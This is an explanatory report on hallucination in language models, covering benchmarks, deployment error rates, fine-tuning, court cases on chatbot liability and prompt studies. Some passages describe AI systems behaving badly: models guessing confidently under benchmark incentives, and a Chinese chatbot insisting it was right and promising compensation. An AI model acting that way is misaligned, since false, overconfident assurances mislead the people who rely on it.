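SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience ask for one short fact at a time. A letter to a customer or a legal memo may make dozens of claims, so its error rate depends on whether a tester counts false claims or answers that contain one. If 1% of claims are false and the errors are independent, an answer with 40 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one. In practice one mistake often leads to another, so the errors will probably be concentrated in fewer answers. In a conversation, the model's earlier replies also become part of its input,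 so a false statement in one reply can carry over into the next.

Some newer tests grade whole documents. Harvey LAB-AA, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal software company Harvey, consists of 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice. Three judges grade each piece of work against a list of criteria, and the current version also checks it against the task's source documents. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. This strict rule matches the risk to a law firm, where one invented precedent can discredit an otherwise sound filing.

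Another test, GDP.pdf, has 100 tasks based on long professional documents, with about 13 criteria per task. Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion in 31% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in 27%. An answer also fails if it leaves something out, so these figures do not measure hallucination alone. They show how small failures add up over a long answer. A model with a 91% chance of meeting each of 13 criteria independently would meet all of them 29% of the time.

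An improvement on one kind of task may carry over only slightly to another. Moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra nearly halved the hallucination rate on short questions but improved results here by only four percentage points.

### Why a public score does not predict a deployer's own rate

Artificial Analysis made its test difficult on purpose. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, and they tried them on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard enough. Most customers ask easier questions, so a model that was wrong on 12% of this test should be wrong much less often on theirs.

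A model can be wrong more often in deployment than on public leaderboards when customers ask about facts that hardly appear in its training text. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is wrong on 1% of general questions about insurance and on 40% of questions about the small print of one insurer's policies. If nine in ten of the insurer's customers ask general questions, the model is wrong 4.9% of the time. If only half do, the same model is wrong 20.5% of the time. No public leaderboard reports the 40% error rate on that insurer's small print.

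Test conditions also differ from those in deployment. Each test question has a single right answer and supplies all the necessary context, such as a software version number, whereas a customer may ask whether "my policy" covers a burst pipe without saying which policy. But many deployers give the model documents to work from, which the test does not allow. The error rate for summarising a supplied document is a separate measurement.

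Fewer than 2% of the questions in the original set had answers that first became public in 2025, the year the test appeared. A retailer whose customers ask about this month's prices therefore learns little from it.

The ranking of models can also change with the subject. In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis' announcement of the original test, Claude Opus 4.1 led in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and science. All three models are now old, but a hospital or a bank may still find that the overall leader is not the best choice for its field.

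For some subjects, a deployer may not get answers from the model it chose. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page says that the company's safeguards send many queries about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. The leaderboard entry for Fable 5.2 includes this fallback. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5 in June, it recorded the fallback in about 8% of tasks across its main set of benchmarks, mostly on scientific questions. A biotechnology company's questions could well trigger the fallback much more often, in which case the company would also need the fallback model's error rate.

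Artificial Analysis checked whether its scores depend on the particular questions it used. Across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 had a correlation of 0.991, and the average difference was 0.2 points. This is strong evidence that the test gives consistent results for questions of this kind, but it provides no evidence about other kinds, such as those an insurer's help desk receives. A deployer can use the scores to draw up a shortlist but has to test those models on its own questions before choosing one.

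### What changing the model achieves

Switching models can make a large difference. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the hallucination rate fell from 92% to 51% and accuracy rose by four points. Together, these changes reduced wrong answers as a share of all questions by at least 46%, whatever Sol's accuracy was.

Google's models have changed even more. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that in late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience but had a hallucination rate of 88%. The rate for Gemini 4 Carbon is 4%. The questions have changed since then, but that alone could hardly explain so large a drop. The drop suggests that developers can greatly reduce guessing when they train for it, which fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that much of the guessing comes from incentives.

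An upgrade can also increase hallucination. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 on the original test (67.2% against 65.4%), but its hallucination rate was also higher (72.6% against 63.6%). As a share of all questions, Fable 5.1 was wrong on 23.8% and Fable 5 on 22.0%. A deployer that upgraded would have received about 180 more right answers per 10,000 questions of this kind, and about 180 more wrong ones. The index gives right and wrong answers equal weight, so the two models had the same score. A deployer that loses more from a wrong answer than it gains from a right one would have been better off with the older model.

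The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a similar change in Claude Opus 5, whose hallucination rate rose to 50% because it answers more often when it is uncertain. It was still the most capable model available at the time, according to several benchmarks.

Small differences between scores deserve caution because the measuring method also changes. Fable 5 scored 40 on the index in June, while the percentages published in September imply a score of 43. Artificial Analysis switched to a new grading model between those dates, which may explain the difference. A three-point gap between two competing models could have a similar cause if their scores date from different months.

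A larger or more expensive model does not necessarily guess less. In the original results from Jackson and colleagues, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 got 16% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 26%, while GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, got 39% right and had a rate of 81%. Haiku therefore gave wrong answers to about 22% of all questions, and GPT-5 to about 49%.

Haiku looks much safer in that comparison because it abstained on most of the questions. When it did answer, it was no more reliable than GPT-5. Leaving partially correct replies aside, 58% of Haiku's answers were wrong, against 56% of GPT-5's. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models like Haiku suit systems that can pass an unanswered question to a search tool. In a product with no such tool, customers would mostly get "I don't know", and the answers they did get would still be wrong more often than right.

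### Raising the reasoning effort

Deployers who keep the same model can often pay for it to reason longer. This helps when the model has the information it needs but must work out the answer, as when DeepSeek-R1 spells out a word before counting its letters. It should help much less with a birthday that was never in the training data, because reasoning can't supply the missing date. At best, the extra reasoning reveals that the model has no basis for an answer.

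The results at the highest effort settings are consistent with this. On the current leaderboard, raising Fable 5.2 from high to maximum effort increases its accuracy from 77% to 79% and lowers its wrong answers from about 13% of all questions to about 12%, a drop that may be partly due to rounding. On the earlier leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra scored one point lower at extra-high effort than at high effort.

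Maximum effort is expensive, though. On Artificial Analysis' main set of benchmarks, Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task at maximum effort and $2.72 one setting below. It produced about 11 times as many tokens at the maximum as at the lowest setting. These comparisons are between settings that already use a lot of reasoning, so they don't show what happens when a deployer switches reasoning off to save money. For simple factual questions, it makes sense to test a middle setting before paying for the highest.

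### Fine-tuning: new facts or better abstention?

An organisation that runs an open model can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on the organisation's own examples. It may be tempted to do this to teach the model facts it lacks. An insurer, for example, might train the model on several thousand questions about its policies, paired with the right answers.

Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of this kind of training in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They used PaLM 2-M, a Google model that is now several generations old. They sampled the model's answers to each question and sorted the facts into known and unknown according to whether it ever produced the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of examples with different proportions of unknown facts.

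The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, it became worse at answering other questions it could answer before, and the loss grew with the number of unknown examples it had learned. One explanation is that such examples train a model to give answers its existing knowledge does not support, and that it then does the same on other questions. Stopping the training early prevented most of the damage, because by then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones.

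Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". The fine-tuned model then abstained on many of the test questions and answered the rest more accurately. Its accuracy on the questions it answered also no longer fell with further training. This was a small experiment on short questions with one old model, so it shows that fine-tuning can teach abstention but not how well the method works on current models.

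The important step in this experiment is finding out what the particular model doesn't know. If the deployer replaces the model, the training set is out of date and somebody has to sort the questions again.

Fine-tuning a model to abstain loses some right answers, as did the caution that Kalai and colleagues tested on GPT-5. A deployer has to count both the right answers lost and the errors avoided, on questions that were not in the training set. Even if training does no harm, it is a poor way to supply facts that change often, such as policy wording or prices, because every change would require more training. Putting the current document into the model's input is usually simpler.

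## Who is responsible when a deployed model states a falsehood?

Any model a deployer chooses will give some false answers, and sooner or later a customer will act on one. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the refund. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had linked to the page that set out this policy.

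In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case in British Columbia, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said and that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site. Christopher Rivers, a member of the province's Civil Resolution Tribunal, ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The sum is small and the decision does not bind other courts, but other companies have since tried similar defences.

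### Can a business blame the chatbot?

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for all the information there.

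Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used it a few weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so it may not have been a language model. A German case from 2026 is closer to what deployers do now.

Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company whose managing directors are two doctors known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, the chatbot on the company's website was asked whether the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered "yes". In reply to two further questions, it gave them specialist titles that don't exist in Germany. Neither doctor has completed any specialist training.

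According to Aesthetify, an outside firm had built the chatbot and trained it only on the company's website texts and FAQs. Both sides agreed that these contained nothing false about the two doctors' qualifications. The website had once advertised the specialist titles of other doctors at the company, which may be where the error came from.

Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, by calculating probabilities, so no human decision lay behind its answers. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this on 12 May 2026. It relied on an earlier ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice about software that generates contracts from a customer's inputs. Nobody at the company decides what each contract will contain, but the company is still responsible for it. The Hamm court held that the same applies to a business that chooses to put a chatbot on its website and sets the limits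 within which it works.

The court cited two changes Aesthetify made after the complaint as proof that the company had enough control over its chatbot. Aesthetify added a prompt instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained "Facharzt" (German for "medical specialist") and a filter that removed the word from the chatbot's answers. The ability to change a prompt can therefore help make a deployer legally responsible for the answers, even if prompting is an unreliable way to control them. The court did not consider whether the prompt instruction would have worked without the filter.

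The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the false claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the judgment as not final as of June 2026.

A 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). They can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

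A chatbot's lack of legal personhood can also help the company that runs it. *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, an October 2026 article by Cai for the privacy association IAPP, describes a Chinese chatbot that gave a student false information about a university campus. When the student objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. It suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court, and the student did so, claiming nearly 10,000 yuan according to Sixth Tone. The court held that the promise did not bind the provider, because an AI system has no legal status of its own.

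This is compatible with the Air Canada decision. Rivers awarded damages because the airline had carelessly given a customer false information; he did not enforce the chatbot's statement as a promise. In *AI and Liability*, the security expert Schneier (2026) would go further than the Hangzhou court. He argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, and points out that a company is bound by contracts its human agents sign in its name.

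### Is an AI summary the search engine's own statement?

Google's AI Overviews are short texts that a language model writes from search results, shown above the usual links. In January 2026 the owner of the German online shop Verlagshaus24 found that a search for the shop's name and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began with "yes". The overview described subscription traps and frequent name changes, and linked the shop to dubious companies it had no connection with. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding "scam" to the search.

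LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted the publisher and one of its subsidiaries an interim injunction on 28 May. Google had argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that a search engine is liable only after somebody notifies it of an obvious violation. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement, because it presented the material in its own words and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. One of the sources the overview cited was a law firm's warning about a different company.

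The court also considered what would happen if Google were not responsible. The publisher could not sue the owners of the linked websites, because they had never made the false claims. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publisher might have no remedy against a damaging falsehood that took some work to disprove.

The judges thought Google could check its overviews by comparing them with the pages they draw on. This would catch faithfulness errors, such as the invented business connection, but not a falsehood that a linked page already contained. The judges did not decide whether Google must check an overview before anyone complains, because the publisher had complained in February and a similar text still appeared eight days later. Google said it disagreed with the ruling and planned to appeal, as Xpert.Digital's *When AI commits character assassination* (2026) reported in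 June.

Four days after the Munich ruling, another German court rejected a claim about the same feature. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company complained that AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode named its brands when users asked for cheaper imitations. The court held that Google had not "used" the trademarks, because it did not steer the content of the summaries or give the impression that they were its own commercial communication.

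*AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Grünecker, finds that the two rulings take markedly different views of the search engine's role. That is a fair reading, since one court treated the summaries as Google's own content and the other, in Berlin, treated them as a presentation of other people's content. But the Berlin court was applying a test from trademark law and did not have to decide who is responsible for a false statement. A deployer therefore can't rely on the Berlin ruling as a defence when its chatbot gives a customer wrong information.

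### Warnings and the chance to check

Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was on a linked page. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, or why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot.

Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles, which were accurate. The Hamm court found no evidence that consumers think this way. In its view, many consumers trust a computer's answer more because they expect it to make fewer errors than a person. The judges added that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if it had expected customers to distrust the answers.

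Google argued similarly in Munich that users know not to trust AI output blindly and can follow the links. LG München I accepted that users could check but held that this does not release anyone from liability for a false statement. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper front pages, since many readers never turn to the article inside. The court added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link behind it.

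None of these three rulings involved a prominent, specific warning. The Munich court noted that the overview did not indicate that it might be unreliable, and Air Canada and Aesthetify relied on what customers could find elsewhere or already knew. A warning next to the answer might therefore carry more weight, particularly where the claimant has to prove reasonable reliance. But depending on one would be risky when the chatbot's purpose is to give customers information they can act on.

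### When precautions were enough

Warnings did help the provider in Hangzhou. According to Cai, the court held that the provider was not at fault because it had warned of the chatbot's limitations and had safeguards against hallucination. The student had also shown no actual harm. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG reports that the court dismissed the claim in January 2026 and that the judgment is final because neither side appealed.

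In May 2025 OpenAI won a defamation case in the US state of Georgia, *Walters v. OpenAI*, on partly similar grounds. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the complaint accused the radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The court took into account that ChatGPT had warned Riehl about possible errors and that he had not believed the claim. It also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, as the company had worked to reduce such errors and told users about them.

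| Court | Whose system | Claim | Result | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Resolution Tribunal | Air Canada's chatbot, type unknown | Negligent misrepresentation | Airline pays damages | Not binding on other courts |
| Hamm | Built for Aesthetify by an outside firm | Misleading commercial practice | Injunction | Appeal allowed |
| LG München I | Google's own | Harm to a company's reputation | Interim injunction | Google planned to appeal |
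| LG Berlin II | Google's own | Trademark and unfair competition | Claim rejected | First-instance ruling |
| Hangzhou | The provider's own | Damages for false information | Claim rejected | Final |
| Georgia | OpenAI's own | Defamation | Claim rejected | First-instance ruling |

The outcomes differ partly because the claimants asked for different things. The two German injunctions order a company to stop making a statement, and a claimant can get such an order without proving fault. The Hangzhou student wanted money and had to show both fault and harm. Moffatt also had to show carelessness, but Air Canada offered no evidence that it had tested or monitored its chatbot, so the decision doesn't settle whether a deployer with good testing records would have won.

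The Hamm judgment gives some idea of what a court might expect. The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even if its liability had depended on a duty of care. Anyone considering a cosmetic procedure is likely to ask about the doctors' qualifications, and the company should have foreseen that the chatbot might hallucinate an answer. The fix was easy, so the company could reasonably have made it before launch. The court also said that particularly strict standards apply to health care businesses.

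Correcting the answer did not end either German case. Google showed that the original text no longer appeared, but the Munich court wasn't satisfied that the system would never produce it again. Under German law a company can normally remove the risk of repetition only by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeats the statement. Neither Google nor Aesthetify had signed one. A deployer should take legal advice before signing, because a model that samples its answers may produce the same falsehood again.

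### What remains unsettled for businesses that use someone else's model

In four of the six cases, the defendant ran its own AI system. The Munich court reasoned in part that only Google could influence its AI and the algorithms behind it. That reasoning does not fully apply to a business that rents a model, because it can't change the weights and may not control the sampling settings. Schneier gives the example of a restaurant review site that publishes AI summaries. If the site rents its model, a court would have to decide whether writing the prompt and choosing the reviews gives it enough control.

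The Hamm court found a similar degree of control sufficient, which makes its judgment the most relevant of the six for deployers. But it expressly did not decide whether a company is responsible for a falsehood a user provokes with a leading question. It also had no reason to decide whether the firm that built the chatbot, or the developer of the underlying model, shares responsibility. And its discussion of reasonable precautions concerned a question the company could easily have foreseen, whereas users of an open text box also ask questions nobody expects.

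As of June 2026, DLA Piper had found no decided US case like Moffatt's or Aesthetify's. Its lawyers think the Canadian and German decisions may point to a trend of courts effectively holding companies strictly liable for chatbots on their own websites. Two decisions are weak evidence of a trend, especially since one comes from a small-claims tribunal and the other is open to appeal. Still, a deployer planning for the next few years would be unwise to assume courts will move the other way.

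These cases all concern output that reached the public directly. When an employee or professional uses the output first, that person can also be held responsible, as lawyers have been for filing invented citations.

### Could strict responsibility deter useful services?

According to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*, the Hangzhou court warned that strict liability could hinder innovation. Grünecker argues more specifically that if a search engine is liable for every generated sentence as a publisher would be, it has an incentive to restrict what its AI covers, including answers that would have been accurate and useful.

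A customer can sue over a false answer but hardly over "I don't know". Liability therefore gives companies the opposite incentive to a leaderboard that counts only right answers, and it could lead them to withhold too much. The test of GPT-5 by Kalai and colleagues suggests that this risk is real, since making the model more cautious also lost some right answers. Aesthetify's filter, for example, removes the word "Facharzt", which presumably also stops the chatbot from truthfully telling patients which of the company's other doctors are specialists.

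Schneier cites tests from early 2026 in which about 10% of Google's AI Overviews contained mistakes. At that rate, he calculates, five trillion searches a year would produce 16,000 faulty summaries every second, which assumes that every search produces an overview. He expects most of the errors to be harmless, but even a tiny share of harmful ones would expose Google to many lawsuits. The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac is already suing the company in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

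Schneier nevertheless supports liability. If companies had to pay for an employee's error but could blame AI for the same error and pay nothing, they would have another reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with cheaper software. The Munich court also doubted the warnings about deterrence. It noted that people can search without AI summaries, and that Google had claimed but not shown that liability would make AI in search impossible.

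The worry about deterrence seems more serious for a general search engine than for most deployers. Google's system writes about millions of people and companies whose affairs Google doesn't know. An airline or a clinic mostly needs its chatbot to be right about its own fares or doctors, and the business already has that information.

### Statutory duties

The Hamm case rests on consumer law. Germany's Unfair Competition Act forbids misleading statements that could lead a consumer to a decision they would not otherwise make. The court noted that its reading fits the EU directive on unfair commercial practices. Courts elsewhere in the EU apply national laws based on the same directive, so similar claims are possible there, though they don't have to follow the German judgment.

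The EU's AI Act has played a smaller part so far. LG München I held that the Act did not govern the publisher's claim and would at most have let the publisher complain to a supervisory authority, in addition to its other legal remedies. Most of the Act's duties for deployers apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness. Deployers in those fields must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs. The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until December 2027. A deployer with a high-risk use should check the current timetable.

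An ordinary customer-service chatbot usually falls outside the Act's high-risk category. The Act's main requirement for such a system is that people be told they are dealing with AI, and that duty falls mainly on the company that supplies the system. This disclosure does not make the chatbot's answers more accurate.

Data-protection law applies when a false statement concerns an identifiable living person. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) describes the case of a Norwegian who asked ChatGPT about himself and got an invented story that he had murdered his children. The campaign group noyb has filed complaints against AI companies over inaccurate output. The publisher in Munich could not use the GDPR, which protects people, not companies.

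Regulators have begun to specify what they expect. For example, according to Li and colleagues, Sweden's data-protection authority lists retrieval-augmented generation, confidence thresholds and human review as measures that support accuracy. Li and colleagues warn that focusing narrowly on accuracy can backfire, because people check a system less carefully once they believe it is accurate.

### Contracts and insurance

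A deployer can try to limit its liability through its terms with customers. Air Canada said the conditions in its tariff protected it. But it never gave the tribunal a copy of them, and Rivers held that it had not proved this defence, so the case does not show whether such a clause would have worked. Consumer law in many countries restricts such clauses, and a clause can't bind someone who never agreed to it, such as a company that a chatbot defames.

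Contracts with suppliers determine who ultimately bears the loss. Under German competition law, Aesthetify was responsible for the firm that built its chatbot as well as for its own staff. It could try to recover its costs from that firm, but only as far as their contract allowed. Model developers' standard terms commonly make the business customer responsible for checking output and cap the developer's liability, often at the fees paid over a set period. For example, a deployer that pays €2,000 a month under a cap of twelve months' fees can recover at most €24,000, even if a false answer costs it €500,000.

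Insurance may not cover the rest. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An insurer that adopts them can refuse a claim that the same policy might have covered a year earlier. Even without an exclusion, general liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and some kinds of reputational harm. If a customer loses money on a wrong answer, as Moffatt did, the loss is more likely to fall under professional liability insurance, which many deployers don't have. Before launch, a risk manager can ask the insurer in writing which policy would cover each kind of false answer.

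## How much do clearer wording, examples and step-by-step instructions help?

Aesthetify corrected its chatbot with both a prompt instruction and a filter, so its case doesn't show how much the instruction helped. Most false answers contain no telltale word like "Facharzt" that a filter could remove. Deployers therefore try to improve the prompt, usually by describing the task more precisely, adding worked examples or asking the model to reason before it answers.

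### How each technique could work

Clearer wording, examples and step-by-step instructions change the model's input but not its weights. A better prompt can help a model use what it learned in training, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned unless the deployer includes it.

Clearer wording helps when a question has several possible right answers, as when a customer asks about "my policy" without saying which one. Anh-Hoang and colleagues score a prompt's clarity by whether it specifies six things: a role for the model, the task and output format, the units, the relevant date or version, the permitted sources, and a way to handle uncertainty. Their example of a vague prompt is "Tell me about the Swiss capital." The specific version asks for a single city name and tells the model to output "UNKNOWN" if it is unsure. A single name leaves less room for error than a paragraph about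 Bern. But telling the model to abstain when unsure could reduce errors by itself, so comparing these two prompts would not isolate the effect of clear wording.

Few-shot prompting means putting worked examples in the prompt. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates it with a prompt that briefly defines an overdraft and a mortgage, then asks what a credit line is. A model that continues the pattern gives a definition of similar length and style. But neither example explains what a credit line is, so they control the form of the answer more than its truth. Examples can also set an unwanted pattern. If every sample question has a confident answer, the model may give one to every real question too.

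Step-by-step prompting, or chain-of-thought prompting, means asking the model to write out intermediate results, which become part of its input and can support the final answer. Like DeepSeek-R1's built-in reasoning, this can help the model count letters, but it can't supply a birthday that is missing from the training data.

### Dividing hallucinations between prompt and model

Anh-Hoang and colleagues tried to measure how much the prompt and the model each contribute to hallucinations. They reason that an error came from the prompt if rewording the question removes it, and from the model if it persists through every rewording.

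They define Prompt Sensitivity (PS) as the average distance between a model's hallucination rate under each prompt and its mean rate across all prompts:

PS = (1/n) × Σᵢ |H(Pᵢ, M) − H̄(M)|

Here H(Pᵢ, M) is the hallucination rate of model M under prompt Pᵢ, n is the number of prompts, and H̄(M) is the model's mean rate. Suppose a model hallucinates on 40%, 30%, 25%, 25% and 20% of questions under five prompts. Its mean rate is 28%, and the five rates differ from that mean by 5.6 percentage points on average, so PS is 0.056.

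Model Variability (MV) holds the prompt P fixed and compares m models:

MV = (1/m) × Σⱼ |H(P, Mⱼ) − H̄(P)|

H̄(P) is the mean hallucination rate of all the models under that prompt. If three models hallucinate on 20%, 30% and 40% of questions, MV is 0.067.

The experiment tested five open models, now old, on 100 examples each from every dataset. The reported results cover three datasets, including TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. Each question came in five versions: plain, with examples, with a clear instruction, with a request for step-by-step reasoning, and vague or misleading. Averaged over the models, the hallucination rate was 38.3% for the vague or misleading prompts and 18.1% for the step-by-step ones.

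| Model | Hallucination rate, all prompts | PS | MV | Category in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 (13B) | 31.3% | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 28.4% | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed |
| Gwen | 26.7% | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed |
| Mistral 7B | 25.8% | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed |
| DeepSeek 67B | 23.2% | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant |

### Problems with the study

The comparison behind the drop from 38.3% to 18.1% is lopsided, so the drop may not reflect the benefit of a better prompt. The sample "vague" prompt, "Can you tell me more about the Swiss capital, which I think is Geneva?", is a clear question with a false hint in it. In a deployed product, the hint would come from the user, and the deployer can't reword what users type. The sample step-by-step prompt ends by stating that the capital is Bern. If that sentence was part of the prompt and not a sample reply, the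 model only had to repeat it.

A fairer comparison is between step-by-step prompts and the three ordinary kinds. The five models' hallucination rate averaged about 27% across all prompts, which implies about 26% for the three ordinary types if each prompt type had equal weight. On that estimate, step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate by eight points, and the other 12 points of the drop came from avoiding vague or misleading wording.

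Even an eight-point gap is hard to reconcile with another part of the paper. According to the caption of a later chart, the type of prompt "only weakly perturbs" the hallucination rate, and the nearby text describes the differences between formats as small. The vague prompts don't explain the contradiction, because the chart includes them, although the text mentions only the four ordinary and step-by-step formats. The paper doesn't resolve it.

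The categories are even weaker. Anh-Hoang and colleagues call a PS or MV score high if it is above the median of the five models, so the categories only compare these models with one another. Five excellent models would be divided in the same way as five terrible ones, and adding a sixth could change the others' labels. The paper also applies its cutoffs inconsistently, listing Mistral as mixed even though it is below the median on both measures and should be "unclassified".

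The MV formula gives one number for each prompt, but the paper reports one for each model, presumably that model's distance from the group average. A model can be far from the average because it is better than the rest. DeepSeek has the highest MV and the lowest hallucination rate, so its "model-dominant" label may partly reflect its lower error rate.

The two scores also cannot identify a gap in knowledge that all the models share. Suppose none of them learned Adam Kalai's birthday and all of them guess wrong under every prompt. PS and MV are then both zero, and the scheme labels the errors "unclassified", a category meant for random noise. Elsewhere the paper treats errors that all models share as a sign of a bad prompt, but here the cause is a missing fact, which rewording the prompt would not supply.

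The paper's examples raise doubts about the labelling. It labels "Pluto is the largest planet in the solar system" an error internal to DeepSeek, although DeepSeek answered correctly when the prompt included examples. By the study's reasoning, the prompt caused that error. In another example, a step-by-step prompt supposedly corrects LLaMA 2's claim that Marie Curie invented penicillin. The corrected answer, that she discovered radioactivity with Pierre Curie, is also false, because Henri Becquerel discovered it.

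Finally, the study's GPT-4 figures are best ignored. The abstract lists GPT-4 among the models tested, and one table gives hallucination rates for it, but according to the limitations section, the study did not evaluate GPT-4. The same table gives LLaMA 2 a rate of 24.8% on a dataset where an earlier table gives 31.4%.

The study still offers some evidence that older open models made fewer errors when prompted to reason in steps than when users misled them. But when a model lacked the relevant knowledge, the step-by-step prompt sometimes produced a longer answer that was still wrong. Even with the best type of prompt, nearly one answer in five contained a hallucination.

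A deployer can also calculate PS for its own system by running its test questions under several wordings. A high score would suggest that the wording is worth more work, but the score needs to be read alongside the hallucination rates, because it measures only how much they vary between prompts. A model that hallucinates on 5% of questions under one prompt and 15% under another has a PS of 0.05, and so does one that hallucinates on 65% and 75%.

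### Rules written for a particular task

*Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues, October 2026) describes a more careful experiment. It tested detailed rules for a single task, in which models turn written requirements into class diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML). Software designers use these diagrams to show the parts of a system and how they relate. In one case, the requirements for a film shop said that the shop orders films it doesn't have. The model added a supplier and a restocking order, which the text never mentioned.

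Researchers first catalogued the errors in 60 runs of DeepSeek-R1, then turned part of the catalogue into rules for a new prompt. They instructed the model to justify each class in the UML diagram with a quotation from the requirements, to state how many of one thing belong to another only where the text supports it, and to reread the requirements before finishing. The control prompt only described the model as a helpful assistant that creates UML class diagrams.

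Three open models based on Qwen3 drew diagrams for 13 sets of requirements under each prompt, and the researchers compared the results with expert solutions. They scored correctness, which invented elements reduce, and completeness, which omissions reduce, and combined them as

F₁ = 2 × correctness × completeness / (correctness + completeness)

The rules raised one model's score from 78.8% to 84.0%, a second model's from 85.5% to 89.9% and a third's from 83.6% to 86.1%. The average gain was 4.0 points, a little under a quarter of the gap to a perfect score.

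This is better evidence than the comparison of vague and step-by-step prompts, because the requirements stayed the same and only the deployer's instructions changed. But there were only 13 cases, and the smallest of the three gains was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. F₁ also reflects omissions as well as inventions, so it isn't a hallucination rate. The control prompt contained almost no guidance, so a deployer that already has a decent prompt should expect a smaller gain.

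Rules like these may need rewriting when the model changes. In the DeepSeek-R1 runs, 48% of the errors were mismatches between the model's reasoning and the diagram it then produced. In 20 runs of the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only 6% of the errors were of this kind, and most were departures from the requirements. The second sample is small, but it suggests that a prompt written to prevent one model's errors can miss the ones its successor makes.

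Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5-chat on industrial tasks such as planning a software project and diagnosing a cooling fault. They ran each of five methods 100 times on one fixed prompt. GPT-5-chat then judged whether each result was better or worse than its answer to the unmodified prompt, considering accuracy, clarity and directness.

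| Method | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a description of each component to the data | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Give four parts of the task to separate prompts in sequence | 80 | 19 | 1 |
| Add a glossary of technical abbreviations | 77 | 22 | 1 |
| Repeat the prompt until two answers in a row are similar | 75 | 18 | 7 |
| Extract the facts from the prompt, then write from those facts alone | 34 | 25 | 41 |

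The result for repeating the prompt casts doubt on the judging. That method repeats the prompt until two answers are similar and returns the last one, which the judge compares with the first. Both answers come from the same model and the same prompt. Waiting for two similar answers might filter out an unusual first answer, but hardly often enough to make the last answer better in 75 runs and worse in only seven. The judge probably favoured the method's answers for some other reason. Freeman and colleagues randomised the order of the two answers, but a comment they quote from the judge refers to "the Method response", so the judge's input may have shown which answer was which.

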